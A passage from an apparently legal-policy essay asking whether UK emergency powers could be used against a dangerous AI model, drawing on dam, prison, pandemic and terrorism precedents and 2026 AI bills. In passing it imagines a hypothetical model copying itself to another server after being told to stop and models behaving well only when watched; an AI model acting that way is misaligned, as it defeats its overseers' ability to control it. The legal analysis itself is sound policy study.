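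Part 1 of the CCA defines "emergency" in nearly the same way as Part 2, though Part 1 also covers damage confined to a single place. So if the dam was an emergency for the council and the fire service, it was probably one for ministers too, unless its scale was too small. But plans under Part 1 also cover emergencies that are only "likely to occur", so the local bodies never had to decide whether one was already happening.

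The dam's history before the collapse fits the argument less well. An engineer inspected Toddbrook in 2018, and his report, which reached the owner in April 2019, correctly identified the risk from the spillway. He gave the owner 18 months to investigate and did not ask it to lower the water in the meantime. Nobody called it an emergency that spring, although the spillway was already weak. The grid test on Model A is much more like that report than like the collapsing slab. A closer match for the slab would be Model A copying itself to another server after an engineer told it to stop.

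An advocate could answer that people should have been more worried in April. Balmforth criticised the inspection report for conveying no urgency, and he noted that the reservoir complied with the law throughout. It had also survived significant floods without apparent damage, and the flood that broke it was far smaller than the one it should have been able to carry. The dam was unsafe despite its record and its legal compliance, which is a fair warning about AI models that have run for months without incident. But this does not prove that a minister could have used emergency powers in April, and on the usual understanding of "urgent" I doubt that many lawyers would have advised it.

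#### California's overcrowded prisons

The best judicial support comes from California. Its Emergency Services Act lets the governor proclaim a state of emergency when there are "conditions of disaster or of extreme peril to the safety of persons and property". The conditions must also be, or be likely to be, too much for any single city or county to handle, and require help from across a wider region. "Conditions" is at least as broad as "situation", and the definition does not include the word "imminent".

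In October 2006 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger used the Act to deal with overcrowded prisons. The state held more than 15,000 prisoners in places such as gymnasiums and dayrooms, about 1,500 of them in triple bunks. Schwarzenegger had twice proposed legislation and then called a special session, which ended without the legislature acting. His proclamation let the prison service pay private companies to house prisoners in other states. The prison guards' union sued, and a trial court ruled against him.

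The state's Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2008 in *California Correctional Peace Officers' Association v. Schwarzenegger*, available on FindLaw. The union had argued, much as an AI developer might today, that the Act was meant for "acute emergencies", which arrive at an observable time, do particular harm and then pass. A prison officer had testified that overcrowding at his prison was chronic and had not become noticeably worse or better for many months. The court upheld the proclamation without requiring the governor to identify when a bad situation had become an emergency.

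In a separate dispute over the private contracts, the union also objected that the state had created the urgency itself by neglecting the prisons for years. The court replied that the emergency existed and it didn't matter who had caused it. A government that had ignored warnings about AI could expect the same objection, and this ruling would help it respond.

The case may be of limited help with AI. The court dismissed the "acute emergencies" argument in one sentence, saying that it made no sense and that the union had offered no other analysis, so a better-argued version might do better. Most of the ruling concerns whether the Act applies to property that the state controls. The union did not dispute the governor's facts, but an AI company probably would. British courts are also free to ignore the ruling, because it interprets another country's statute.

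More importantly, people in the prisons were already being hurt. The union's own president had told a legislative committee that his members faced an average of nine assaults a day. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported the governor's figure of 316 melees in the year before the proclamation. Sewage had spilled and polluted groundwater. The ruling therefore supports treating a long-standing condition as an emergency, but not a condition that has not yet harmed anybody.

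At Toddbrook, by contrast, the dam injured nobody, but no court examined the legal position. A government defending an order against Model A would need a case in which a judge accepted that a danger was an emergency even though it had not yet caused harm, and neither of these cases meets both conditions.

### Emergencies declared on a forecast

Officials have also declared emergencies because of what they expected to happen. On 27 August 2005, two days before Hurricane Katrina came ashore in Louisiana, President George W. Bush declared a federal emergency there under the Stafford Act, the disaster-relief law. On 25 February 2020 London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, declared a local emergency over Covid-19. The city did not confirm a case among its residents until early March.

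San Francisco's declaration rested on the same Act as the prison proclamation. For a city, as for the whole state, the Act requires "conditions" of disaster or extreme peril within its boundaries. The mayor evidently thought such conditions could exist before the city knew of any infected residents. If that was right, the peril can come from something that has not yet arrived.

These examples show that an emergency declaration can be lawful, or at least that officials can make one without much controversy, before the expected harm reaches the people it covers. They are less helpful in deciding whether a model sitting on a server is an emergency. Katrina had already crossed Florida, and aircraft were measuring it over the Gulf of Mexico. The coronavirus had already killed thousands of people in China and infected others in California. In both cases the hazard was active and heading for the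 people the declaration covered, and only its arrival was a forecast. Model A is dangerous, but no harm from it is on the way unless somebody steals it, releases it or loses control of it.

The declarations were also fairly mild. Louisiana's brought federal money and supplies, and San Francisco's made it easier to move staff and spend money quickly. (The order to stay at home came three weeks later, under public health law.) If the storm had turned out to sea, the main loss would have been the cost of the preparations. No court seems to have ruled on whether either declaration came too early, perhaps because hardly anyone had a reason to complain. The owner of a data centre that ministers had closed would have a strong reason to do so.

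California's statute goes further than either example. It lists "the Governor's warning of an earthquake or volcanic prediction" as a cause of a state of emergency, separately from an earthquake itself, so a forecast alone can be enough. The list ends with "other conditions", so a Californian governor could argue that an official warning about an AI model also qualifies. An opposing lawyer would reply that the legislature had no need to list earthquake predictions if predictions counted anyway. The prison case does not resolve this reasonable objection, because it did not involve a prediction.

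### What "preventing" implies

Another argument rests on the purpose of emergency laws. A law that gives ministers powers to prevent harm must let them act before the harm occurs. The CCA refers repeatedly to prevention, in its test of necessity and its definition of serious delay, which would be strange if it applied only after the damage was done.

California's Act has similar language. During a state of emergency, the governor can direct state agencies to prevent "actual and threatened damage", and can spend money on threatened as well as actual emergency conditions. These provisions make it very hard to argue that emergency powers can't be used until someone has died.

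But the CCA's wording limits this argument. Under Part 1, a minister can order a local body to act for the purpose of "preventing the occurrence of an emergency". Part 2, which governs emergency regulations, has no such phrase. The regulations must prevent, control or mitigate "an aspect or effect" of an emergency that is at least about to occur. Parliament evidently knew how to write a power to stop emergencies from arising, but included it only in the provisions on local planning.

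This makes little difference for a cracked dam. If the crack is the emergency, the flood is one of its effects, and ministers can act to prevent the flood. The same reasoning works for Model A if the badly guarded model is the emergency and the blackout is its effect. But if the blackout is the emergency, ministers can act only when it is about to occur, and the law's purpose does not let them act sooner. The word "preventing" therefore helps to show that ministers can use their powers before harm occurs, but it can't settle whether a dangerous model counts as an emergency, so a government would still need steps 2 and 4.

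### Why every chemical plant is not an emergency

The most obvious objection to the "situation" argument is that it would also cover ordinary industrial hazards. A large chemical plant holds enough toxic material to kill thousands of people, as the leak at Bhopal in India did in 1984. The plant exists now, and it "may cause" deaths, injuries and contamination. If a standing danger is enough for an emergency, ministers could apparently seize any chemical plant in Britain, along with the nuclear power stations and most of the dams.

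Advocates would reply that the rest of the trigger excludes hazards that somebody is already managing. The seriousness condition helps their argument least, since a disaster at a chemical plant would be serious. Urgency helps more, because a plant that has run safely under inspection for thirty years gives ministers no reason to act this week. The last-resort condition is probably the most important. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, inspectors can order a plant to stop an activity at once if they believe that it risks serious personal injury, so ministers would struggle to explain why they needed emergency regulations as well.

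Official guidance also makes a minister less likely to try to take over a well-run plant, though it does not change what the CCA means. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* notes that the Cabinet Office reserves the CCA for its highest category of emergency, such as a Chernobyl-scale industrial accident. Ready Scotland, the Scottish government's guidance for emergency planners, describes emergency powers as a "safety net" for when existing powers prove insufficient.

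The law regulates AI models much less than chemical plants. Britain can restrict exports of dangerous software, but these rules would not directly stop a British company from using British technology, according to a 2026 article on Mondaq, a legal news site. A health and safety inspector might try to apply the 1974 Act to an AI developer, since the Act also protects the public from risks created by an employer's work, but it is unclear whether this would succeed. That uncertainty could help ministers justify emergency regulations under the CCA, because such regulations can be necessary if finding out whether existing law is reliable would risk serious delay.

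The reply therefore explains fairly well why ministers could not use emergency powers against an ordinary chemical plant, but not why the plant isn't an emergency. Urgency and last resort are conditions in the CCA that are separate from its definition of "emergency". If step 5 is correct as it stands, every town with a large chemical works has been in an emergency for decades. A judge would probably look for a way to avoid that conclusion, and the easiest would be to hold that a hazard does not "threaten" damage merely because it could cause some.

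The argument is stronger if its advocates accept this and narrow their claim. On the narrower version, a hazard threatens serious damage only when the safeguards around it are failing, missing or too weak for the danger. For example, the World Health Organization allows two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep live smallpox virus in secure freezers, and these stocks are not regarded as an emergency. A vial of the same virus left on a bus would be an emergency before any passenger fell ill, because nothing would be containing it.

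This version fits Toddbrook, where the emergency began when the spillway broke up, not when engineers first noted its weaknesses. Its definition also excludes the well-run chemical plant, which the broader definition could not do. But it covers less than some advocates want. If Model A's developer keeps it on a secure system, lets nobody outside use it and can reliably switch it off, the grid test result does not make it an emergency, however alarming the score. The same result might well do so if the server were unsecured, a copy had been stolen or a public release were planned for Friday.

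A harder case is a model whose safeguards nobody can properly assess. Engineers know roughly how much water a spillway must carry, which is how Balmforth could conclude that Toddbrook's design was inadequate. No comparable figure exists for the controls on a model that might behave well only while people are watching it. An advocate would treat unproven safeguards as missing, which is cautious but would bring back the problem of the chemical plants, because every sufficiently capable new model could become an emergency on the day its developer finished it. It is more defensible to require that ministers have some positive evidence of weakness, such as a successful break-in or an ignored instruction to stop.

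### A model that exists and a model that is only expected

The "situation" argument works only for a model that already exists. It does not cover the letter in which the head of Model A's company warns a minister about the next version. Nobody can yet inspect a server running that version or steal a copy of it, and step 2 fails because the dangerous state of affairs has not come about. The warning is closer to the planner's worry about floods in thirty years than to the cracked dam. It may be true, and it may be a very good reason to pass a law, but it does not mean that an emergency is occurring.

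An advocate could argue that the emergency is the race between companies to build something uncontrollable, which exists now. But if a trend towards danger is enough, it becomes difficult to say what isn't an emergency. Climate change, antibiotic resistance and an ageing nuclear arsenal are all present conditions that may lead to terrible harm. The narrower version of the argument avoids this problem by requiring that a particular safeguard has failed around a particular hazard, a requirement that a model nobody has built can't meet.

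The remaining route in the CCA is to show that an emergency is about to occur, which is easier when the event has a date. In March 2019 the House of Commons Library (2019) recorded press speculation that ministers might use the CCA to manage Britain's departure from the European Union without a deal. They never used the powers, but the departure had a date fixed in law, so they could at least have said when the disruption would begin. Similarly, if a developer announces that it will publish a dangerous model's weights on Friday, the minister can name the event and the day. The minister could not name either on the basis of a warning that some future model might be uncontrollable.

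A dangerous AI system can exist before its developer finishes training it. Developers train a large model over weeks or months and save copies along the way. If testers find a dangerous ability in one of those copies, the argument applies to that copy. A minister could then try to stop the company from releasing it or leaving it unprotected. It is less clear whether the minister could also stop the rest of the training, because the more capable system it would produce is still only expected.

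### Who makes this argument about AI

The six steps above are an analysis based on the statute and the older examples, and no court or government appears to have adopted them. Kevin Frazier's *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) contains a related idea. It says that those most concerned about AI expect American states to have to respond to "threatened or realized" acts of AI aggression. The word "threatened" suggests that a state might respond before any harm occurs. But the paper is about Cold War clauses in 35 state constitutions that help legislatures keep government running after a disaster, and it notes that courts have not tested what can trigger them. A threatened attack is also a narrower idea than a model that is dangerous because of what it can do.

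The United States government has come closer to treating an existing AI system as an emergency than anyone has in published work. According to Mondaq, it ordered the American company Anthropic in 2026 to suspend foreign access to two of its models, Claude Mythos and Fable, because it feared people could turn them into weapons. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it had to suspend access for everyone. Officials were evidently willing to treat the abilities of existing models as a reason to act at once. But they acted under export-control rules, and a government has a weaker case for using emergency powers when its ordinary powers are enough.

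Other people who want governments to act early tend to ask for new law, as Sobel does with his proposed shutdown power. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, recommends that governments give themselves crisis powers with "pre-defined trigger conditions" and agree in advance which AI risks are unacceptable. Campaigners for a new trigger have little reason to argue that the existing one works, since a minister who believed them could use that as an excuse not to legislate. This may be part of why the "situation" argument is hard to find in print.

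## The case that a forecast of AI catastrophe is not an emergency

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe think that ministers have no power to act on a warning alone, and some people who don't fear one think that ministers should never have it. They have three main arguments:

- The words of emergency statutes do not cover forecasts, because a forecast is not an event or situation.
- Ministers must use ordinary law, or ask Parliament for more of it, before they turn to emergency powers.
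- Ministers and judges should not stretch the definition of an emergency even if the words allow it, because later governments would stretch it further.

People often treat the arguments that a forecast of AI catastrophe is not an emergency as one argument, although evidence for one may be useless for another. For instance, Britain's inability to switch off an AI model is not evidence about what "emergency" means in law.

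### Why a forecast is not a situation

A forecast is someone's opinion about the future, unlike a cracked dam, which already exists. The letter from the head of Model A's company is an event only in the trivial sense that someone sent it, because nobody has yet built the system it describes.

The CCA lets ministers make regulations when an emergency "is about to occur" as well as when one is occurring. This wording counts against the reply that the forecast, if true, describes a present emergency because the country is already at risk. If being at risk were itself an emergency, every emergency that was about to occur would already be occurring, and Parliament would have had no reason to mention the two separately. The wording makes more sense if there is a stage when the emergency is close but has not begun, and an earlier stage when ministers have no special powers. A catastrophe that might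 happen at some point in the next ten years seems to belong to the earlier stage.

This seems to defeat most developer warnings, but not the argument that a badly guarded model is a "situation", which relies on a weakness that an inspector can find today. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, LBC reported. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the chance in any one month, roughly the longest a set of emergency regulations can last, would be about one in 1,100. On those numbers, it would be odd to tell Parliament that the emergency was about to occur.

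Under the CCA, ministers must decide whether an emergency exists or is about to occur, not multiply the size of a harm by its probability. A small chance of an enormous disaster fits that test badly. Someone who took the estimate seriously would find this maddening, because a one in 1,100 chance of killing everyone in Britain in a month amounts to about 60,000 expected deaths, far more than most floods cause. This may be a fault in the Act, but correcting it would be up to Parliament.

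### What changed between the draft bill and the Act

The government published a draft of the CCA in June 2003. Its definition of an emergency included threats to the country's political, administrative or economic stability, and another clause could have stopped the courts from reviewing emergency regulations. That November, a joint committee of MPs and peers warned that "in the wrong hands" the bill could undermine or even remove the laws on which the British constitution rests, according to *Liberties and democracy at risk* by the civil liberties group Statewatch. Statewatch's *UK Civil Contingencies Bill revised and just as dangerous as before* (2004) reports that the government then dropped both provisions from the bill it introduced on 7 January 2004.

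The words about stability would have covered some forecasts about AI. Some people predict that AI will put millions out of work, or that politicians will gradually hand over so many decisions to it that elections stop mattering. Those are threats to economic and political stability, but they need not involve any of the harms on the CCA's present list. A critic can fairly say that the government considered a definition wide enough for such forecasts and withdrew it. But the change narrowed only the kinds of harm covered, so it does not help the critic against a forecast that AI will kill people or cut off the electricity.

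Some MPs also tried to make the definition of an emergency stricter about timing. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2004), a transcript of the committee debate on 3 February, shows that the Liberal Democrat Richard Allan wanted the definition to require a threat of "immediate" damage and to replace "serious" with "severe". He compared the drafted definition to a cheap lock that anyone could open with a credit card.

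Allan's best example was Britain after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The country faced a clearly defined threat, but nobody had attacked it yet, so Parliament had time to debate and pass an ordinary anti-terrorism law that December. Two Conservatives, Nigel Evans and Oliver Heald, saw difficulties with Allan's wording. Evans pointed out that planners might call something immediate if it was six months away, and Heald said a matter could be extremely urgent even though the damage was months off.

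The parliamentary debate is awkward to cite against acting early, because the definition Parliament enacted does not include the word "immediate". An opposing lawyer would say that MPs considered a stricter wording and passed the CCA without it. The point is fair but not decisive, because governments resist opposition amendments for many reasons and other parts of the CCA already require urgency.

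Ministers' statements also favour a broad definition. In July 2004 the government told the House of Lords that it had narrowed the definition only as far as was "prudent" (Hansard, *HL Deb 05 July 2004 vol 663 cc603-54*, 2004). By October it was arguing that the definition had to be broad because the range of possible emergencies was broad. It called the definition "just the starting point" (Hansard, *HL Deb 19 October 2004 vol 665 cc716-64*, 2004) and relied on the other conditions to prevent misuse.

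Under *Pepper v Hart*, a 1992 House of Lords decision, British judges can use a minister's statement in Parliament to interpret an Act only if the Act's wording is ambiguous, is obscure or leads to an absurd result, and if the statement itself is clear. A judge who looked at the statements on this Act would find ministers defending a wide definition of emergency and pointing to the last-resort condition as one of the real safeguards. The drafting history therefore supports the claim that ministers must consider ordinary law more strongly than the claim that a forecast can never be an emergency.

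### The "chronic risk" label

More recent official documents seem to support the critics. The National Risk Register is the government's public list of dangers the country should prepare for. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis did not commit himself, but said that the 2025 edition treats AI as a "chronic risk". According to his answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI is also part of the government's Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers medium to long-term challenges.

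A developer fighting a shutdown order would certainly quote this. If the government's own planners regard AI as a long-term challenge, the developer's barrister could ask why it had suddenly become an emergency. The minister would need to point to something that had changed, such as the theft or escape of an AI system. Another general warning might not be enough.

But civil servants use the label to decide what to prepare for and how, not to apply a legal test, and the CCA does not mention the register. The label also describes AI as a whole, whereas a minister who made regulations would have to specify one emergency. Climate change is a long-term problem too, yet a flood made worse by it can still be an emergency. Jarvis's answer also mentions a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include loss-of-control scenarios. The label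 is good evidence that the government did not think it was in an AI emergency in February 2026, but it doesn't show that a particular model could never cause one.

### Why ordinary law comes first

The last-resort condition is a bigger obstacle to using emergency powers on the basis of a forecast than the definition of an emergency is. During the 2004 debate, the Conservative MP John Horam asked about ships that had crossed the Atlantic to be dismantled at Hartlepool, where people feared contamination. According to TheyWorkForYou, the Home Office minister Fiona Mactaggart replied that ministers would not contemplate emergency powers because existing legislation had dealt with the ships. She did not have to decide whether the ships threatened serious damage, because the case would fail the test of necessity anyway.

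A forecast usually also leaves time to make new law, which makes it hard to argue that ordinary law is too slow. Suppose experts tell ministers in January that someone will probably build an uncontrollable model by Christmas. Parliament could pass a law by the spring. If ministers wait until December instead, they may well be able to show that the matter is urgent, but by then they will probably have more than a forecast, because the model will exist or nearly exist.

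Allan made a similar point about foot-and-mouth disease, which had spread through British farms in 2001. He argued that outbreaks of animal disease are predictable, so any powers needed to stop the movement of animals should always be in force. He regarded any use of emergency regulations for a foreseeable danger as a failure of government. The same could be said of AI, which developers have publicly warned about for years.

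Heald's remark about urgency helps to explain a gap in this reasoning, which is that the last chance to prevent a harm can come long before the harm itself. If a company plans to publish Model A's weights on Friday, criminals might not use them for a year, but no law that Parliament passes after Friday will get them back. Ministers could then truthfully say that they could not wait, but they would still have to show that an emergency existed or was about to occur.

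#### Covid-19

The government's choice not to use Part 2 of the CCA for Covid-19 is the critics' best precedent. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs in March 2020 that ministers had known about the problem too early for it to qualify as an emergency under the Act. If a virus that was already killing people in Britain did not qualify because ministers had seen it coming, a catastrophe that experts have predicted for years would seem to have no chance of qualifying.

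This argument is hard to accept as an interpretation of the definition. The CCA does not require an emergency to be a surprise, and the virus plainly threatened serious damage to human welfare. The argument makes more sense as a point about urgency and last resort, since the government had time to put the Coronavirus Act through Parliament and had other powers to use meanwhile. It imposed England's first lockdown through regulations under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984.

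Ministers may also have had a less respectable reason for using the ordinary law, which was more convenient for a government that wanted to move quickly with little interference. Emergency regulations under the CCA lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days. The health secretary instead signed the lockdown regulations in late March under an urgent procedure in the ordinary law, and the Commons did not vote on them until May. Because ministers had a choice of powers, their decision is weak evidence of how a court would read the CCA if they had no alternative to it, which is closer to the position with AI.

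#### Ordinary law for risks that "could arise"

Parliament can write ordinary powers that apply to forecasts. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, before Parliament in 2026, updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (4 September 2026) would let ministers give directions if they consider that a national security risk "arises or could arise" from an organisation's use of another company's products. A minister could forbid certain important organisations to use a product or order them to disable it, as long as the direction was necessary and proportionate.

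With such a power, a minister who had only the grid test result could tell electricity companies to keep Model A off their networks, since "could arise" is much easier to satisfy than "about to occur". But the power would apply to a product's users, so it would not stop Model A's developer from training it or thieves from copying it. It would weaken the case for emergency regulations to protect the grid, but do little to weaken the case for regulations to secure the model.

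### What a lack of powers shows

Campaigners for new legislation often say that the government lacks the powers it needs. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, reported in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by a law firm, the Centre considered the existing safeguards fragile because they relied heavily on AI companies' voluntary promises. The Centre recommended new emergency powers to obtain information from the companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models.

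It is not clear that this helps critics of the "situation" argument, though they might cite it as expert support. Gevao's summary does not mention the CCA, and the Centre's complaint is compatible with two different views of how the CCA applies. One is that a dangerous model does not meet the definition of an emergency. The other is that it does, but that regulations drafted overnight by people who have never dealt with the company would be a poor way to control it. If the second view is right, there is good reason to pass new legislation but no reason to read the definition narrowly.

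Lord Clement-Jones's complaint about the lack of a "clear statutory power" has the same ambiguity. Part 2 of the CCA could give ministers a real but unclear power, and a minister who had to decide urgently whether to close a data centre would have good reason to want a clearer one. According to LBC, Lord Clement-Jones's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have created a legal mechanism for the state to intervene if a model malfunctioned.

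The government rejected the idea on 11 September 2026. Its main argument was about whether a British switch would work. It also promised a "long-term, science-led approach" to emerging risks, and officials said they were considering further targeted measures. We cannot tell from this whether ministers think a dangerous model could be an emergency under the CCA.

The lack of ordinary powers may even help a government that wants to use emergency ones. In October 2025 a peer asked which powers ministers were considering for superintelligent AI that threatened national security. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, named none in her answer the following month, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces. She said that existing rules, such as those on data protection, competition and equality, applied to AI. Those rules would do little against a model that could shut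 down the power grid, so ministers could plausibly say that existing law "might be insufficiently effective".

Critics reasonably reply that if the government refuses a shutdown power in September and then uses emergency regulations to give itself one in November, it will look as though it is avoiding the debate a new law would have required. Its lawyers would have to point to something that had happened in between, such as the theft of a model. Another open letter from worried scientists probably would not be enough.

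#### After the rejection

The government made some concessions to its critics that autumn but did not accept a shutdown power. On 12 October it said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the government also planned to study how to respond to incidents involving autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and how to learn from near misses. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October.

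Commentators disagree about how far the new clause goes. Smith (2026) complains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, that the government would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. Miller, in the opinion piece *Cyber security*, thinks the clause does too little. He describes it as a way to gather information after an incident in which somebody has lost oversight or control of an AI agent, with near misses reported voluntarily if at all. Miller adds that when an MP asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

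If Miller is right, even the government's new ordinary law responds to something that has already gone wrong. By November, TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* described the Clement-Jones proposal as "gone". Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, then told MPs he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement letting people intervene when AI systems go wrong. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI. None of these measures would let a minister turn off a model because of a forecast.

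### Why Sobel's amendment does not cover forecasts either

A forecast alone could not trigger the power in amendment NC12, although its backers are among the people most worried about AI. Sobel proposed the amendment with support from Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs. It requires an existing compromise of a relevant network or information system, so neither Model A's result in the grid test nor the developer's letter would be enough. The compromise must also pose a catastrophic risk, which the amendment defines as a "reasonable likelihood" of severe, large-scale harm to life, large-scale disruption to essential services or significant damage to national security.

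The result might be different if Model A copied itself to another server after an engineer told it to stop. If that server belonged to a relevant system, the copying could be a compromise, and the minister would then have to consider how likely the copying was to lead to a catastrophe. The bill's wider definition of "compromise", which the September list of amendments restates for one part of the bill, includes unauthorised access and "anything which enables such access". A hidden back door in a hospital network could therefore be a compromise before anyone used it. A minister might argue that a model that is very good at hacking "enables" access to every network in the country, but a judge would probably reject this argument because it would make the requirement of a compromise almost meaningless.

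NC12 also covers only AI systems that a data centre has "used or deployed", which the amendment defines as making them available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. A model that its developer was still testing in private would not normally qualify, even if it escaped and attacked a hospital. The older CCA has no such restriction, so in this respect it is broader than NC12, which was designed for AI.

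NC12 deals with forecasts by requiring the minister to report to Parliament every six months on the causes and potential causes of AI emergencies, including the development of systems that could escape human oversight. Ministers could order a shutdown only if there were a compromise, and they would have to report to Parliament within seven days of doing so.

Sobel took a different approach in a separate bill introduced in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the non-profit ControlAI drafted the bill, which would ban artificial superintelligence. It defines the banned systems by their capability to disable or get round the human authorities, so the ban would apply even if nothing had gone wrong. Parliament would decide after a full debate whether a capability was too dangerous to allow, and ministers would use special powers only when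 a system had done something. Critics of emergency powers could accept this division of labour even if they disliked the ban.

These proposals do not settle what the CCA means, since a proposal by MPs in 2026 cannot change the meaning of a 2004 Act. NC12 was also an amendment to a bill about network security, which may be why it starts with a compromised network. Still, it shows that people who want an AI emergency power can make a serious attempt to write one and leave forecasts out.

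### Why the words should not be stretched

Even if a lawyer could make a forecast of AI catastrophe fit the CCA's definition of an emergency, many people would still not want ministers to use the Act, because the same reasoning would cover almost any long-term danger a government cared about.

Climate change is the obvious comparison. In May 2019 the House of Commons approved a motion declaring an environment and climate emergency, and many British councils did the same. The motion gave ministers no new powers, and they made no emergency regulations. Climate change "may cause" deaths, homelessness and the destruction of plant and animal life, all of which are on the CCA's lists, and scientists agree far more about climate change than about AI. If a forecast of AI catastrophe were enough to count as an emergency, a minister could argue at least as strongly for banning petrol cars by emergency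 regulation.

An opponent of that minister could do the same. In the United States, campaigners urged President Biden to declare a national climate emergency so that he could restrict oil and gas, but he did not. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared a national energy emergency so that companies could produce more oil and gas. The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, so each side could describe its own long-term worry as one. A British definition that included contested forecasts could similarly let whoever had won the last election choose the emergency.

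Someone who wants to act on AI could reply that the trigger's other conditions prevent this. Britain has had a Climate Change Act since 2008, and Parliament has had decades to pass more laws, so ministers could hardly show that emergency regulations on petrol cars were urgent and necessary. This is a good answer as long as ministers and judges apply those conditions strictly, but critics doubt that they would. Allan expected the press and the opposition to demand action after any frightening event, and thought ministers would use emergency regulations to be seen to act. He wanted tighter definitions partly to protect ministers from that temptation.

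The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, raises the same concern about AI. It warns that fear of the technology could make it normal for officials to claim emergency powers before any emergency has happened. Its paper *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* accepts that AI could occasionally justify such powers, but argues that neither public anxiety nor a company's internal warning should be enough unless someone independent has examined the claim. It also recommends that declarations lapse quickly, for example after 14 days, unless the legislature approves them, and that legislatures exclude the most sweeping powers, such as seizing property.

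The CCA already meets some of these demands. Its seven-day limit is stricter than Cato's 14 days, and each set of regulations expires within 30 days. But it does not require independent evidence, and it lets ministers confiscate property. Stretching the definition is therefore most dangerous in the first week, when a minister can use broad powers on evidence that nobody outside the government has checked.

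This is a strong argument for demanding good evidence and confining the powers to a specific danger, but a weaker one for waiting until somebody has been hurt. A rule that no forecast can justify emergency powers would have prevented President Bush from declaring an emergency before Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana, and hardly anyone thinks he should have waited. Critics therefore need a way to distinguish the hurricane from a ten-year prediction of AI catastrophe, and most would probably look at how close and how well established the danger is. If so, they object to remote or speculative forecasts, and they disagree less than they think with a minister who acts on a well-documented forecast of a near danger.

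Parliament could also change the definition instead of leaving ministers to stretch it. Crick (2026) reports in *Whole-of-society resilience* that the government's call for views on the CCA closed on 5 October 2026, and lists AI-enabled systems among the things that now make failures spread from one sector to another. The Cabinet Office has promised to respond within 12 weeks, by 28 December. An amendment could specify whether a dangerous capability counts as an emergency and what evidence a minister needs. Until Parliament passes one, a minister who is worried about a model will have to apply the 2004 definition.

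## How close in time the harm must be

A minister who cannot show that an emergency already exists has to show that one is coming soon enough. The statutes describe this differently, with "about to occur" in Britain, "imminent" in Canada and "likely to occur" in Australia. None of them gives a number of days. Judges in other fields have had to interpret similar words, and they have done so in at least three ways:

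- The harm is near in time. A flood due tonight is imminent, and a flood due in ten years is not.
- The harm is certain, though it may be distant. If engineers know that a dam will collapse in twenty years unless someone rebuilds it, the collapse is already imminent in this sense.
- The last chance to prevent the harm is near. If a ship with a poisoned cargo leaves port tonight and nobody can call it back, the danger is imminent tonight, even if the cargo takes six months to reach anyone.

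The choice matters most when nobody knows the date of the harm. Suppose the company behind Model A is training a successor, Model B. Its engineers expect Model B to become impossible to control if training continues, but they can't say whether that will happen next week or in three years.

If the harm must be near in time, the minister probably can't act, because nobody has evidence that it will happen soon. If certainty is enough, the minister can act only if the engineers are practically sure of the outcome. If the test is whether this is the last chance to prevent the harm, the minister can act when the time left to stop the training is running out, but people can't identify their last chance if they don't know when they will lose control. British and European judges have faced a similar problem with terrorism, where the government feared an attack but could not say when it would come.

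### Near in time: an "actual or imminent" emergency

The European Convention on Human Rights lets a government suspend some rights, which lawyers call derogation, during a war or other "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". Judges and officials added the requirement that the emergency be imminent, which is not in the Convention's text. Lord Bingham traces the history of this requirement in the Belmarsh case, *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (House of Lords, 2004).

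The European Court of Human Rights first addressed this question in *Lawless v Ireland* (1961). The Irish government had held a man without charge from July to December 1957, during a campaign of fairly low-level violence by the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The court accepted that there was an emergency because a secret army was operating on both sides of the border and its attacks had increased steadily since the previous autumn. The court also thought that a deadly ambush in early July, just before 12 July, a date when tensions in Northern Ireland usually run high, had revealed an "imminent danger to the nation".

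In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the court did, turned this into a general test. The military government that had seized power in Greece claimed to have faced an emergency. The Commission disagreed, saying that an emergency must be "actual or imminent", involve the whole nation, threaten the organised life of the community and be too serious for ordinary measures. According to Lord Hope, another of the Belmarsh judges, the Commission took the word "imminent" from the French text of *Lawless*. Without that word, the English definition could suggest that the crisis must already have begun.

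Model B would fail this test if a court applied it as the judges did in *Lawless*. The Irish government could point to past violence, a rising number of attacks and a specific date, and the engineers can point to none of these. The Siracusa Principles, which legal experts drew up in 1984 for a similar United Nations treaty, are stricter. They say that a government must not act "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". The principles do not bind any court, but a developer's lawyers would probably quote them.

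### The Belmarsh detentions

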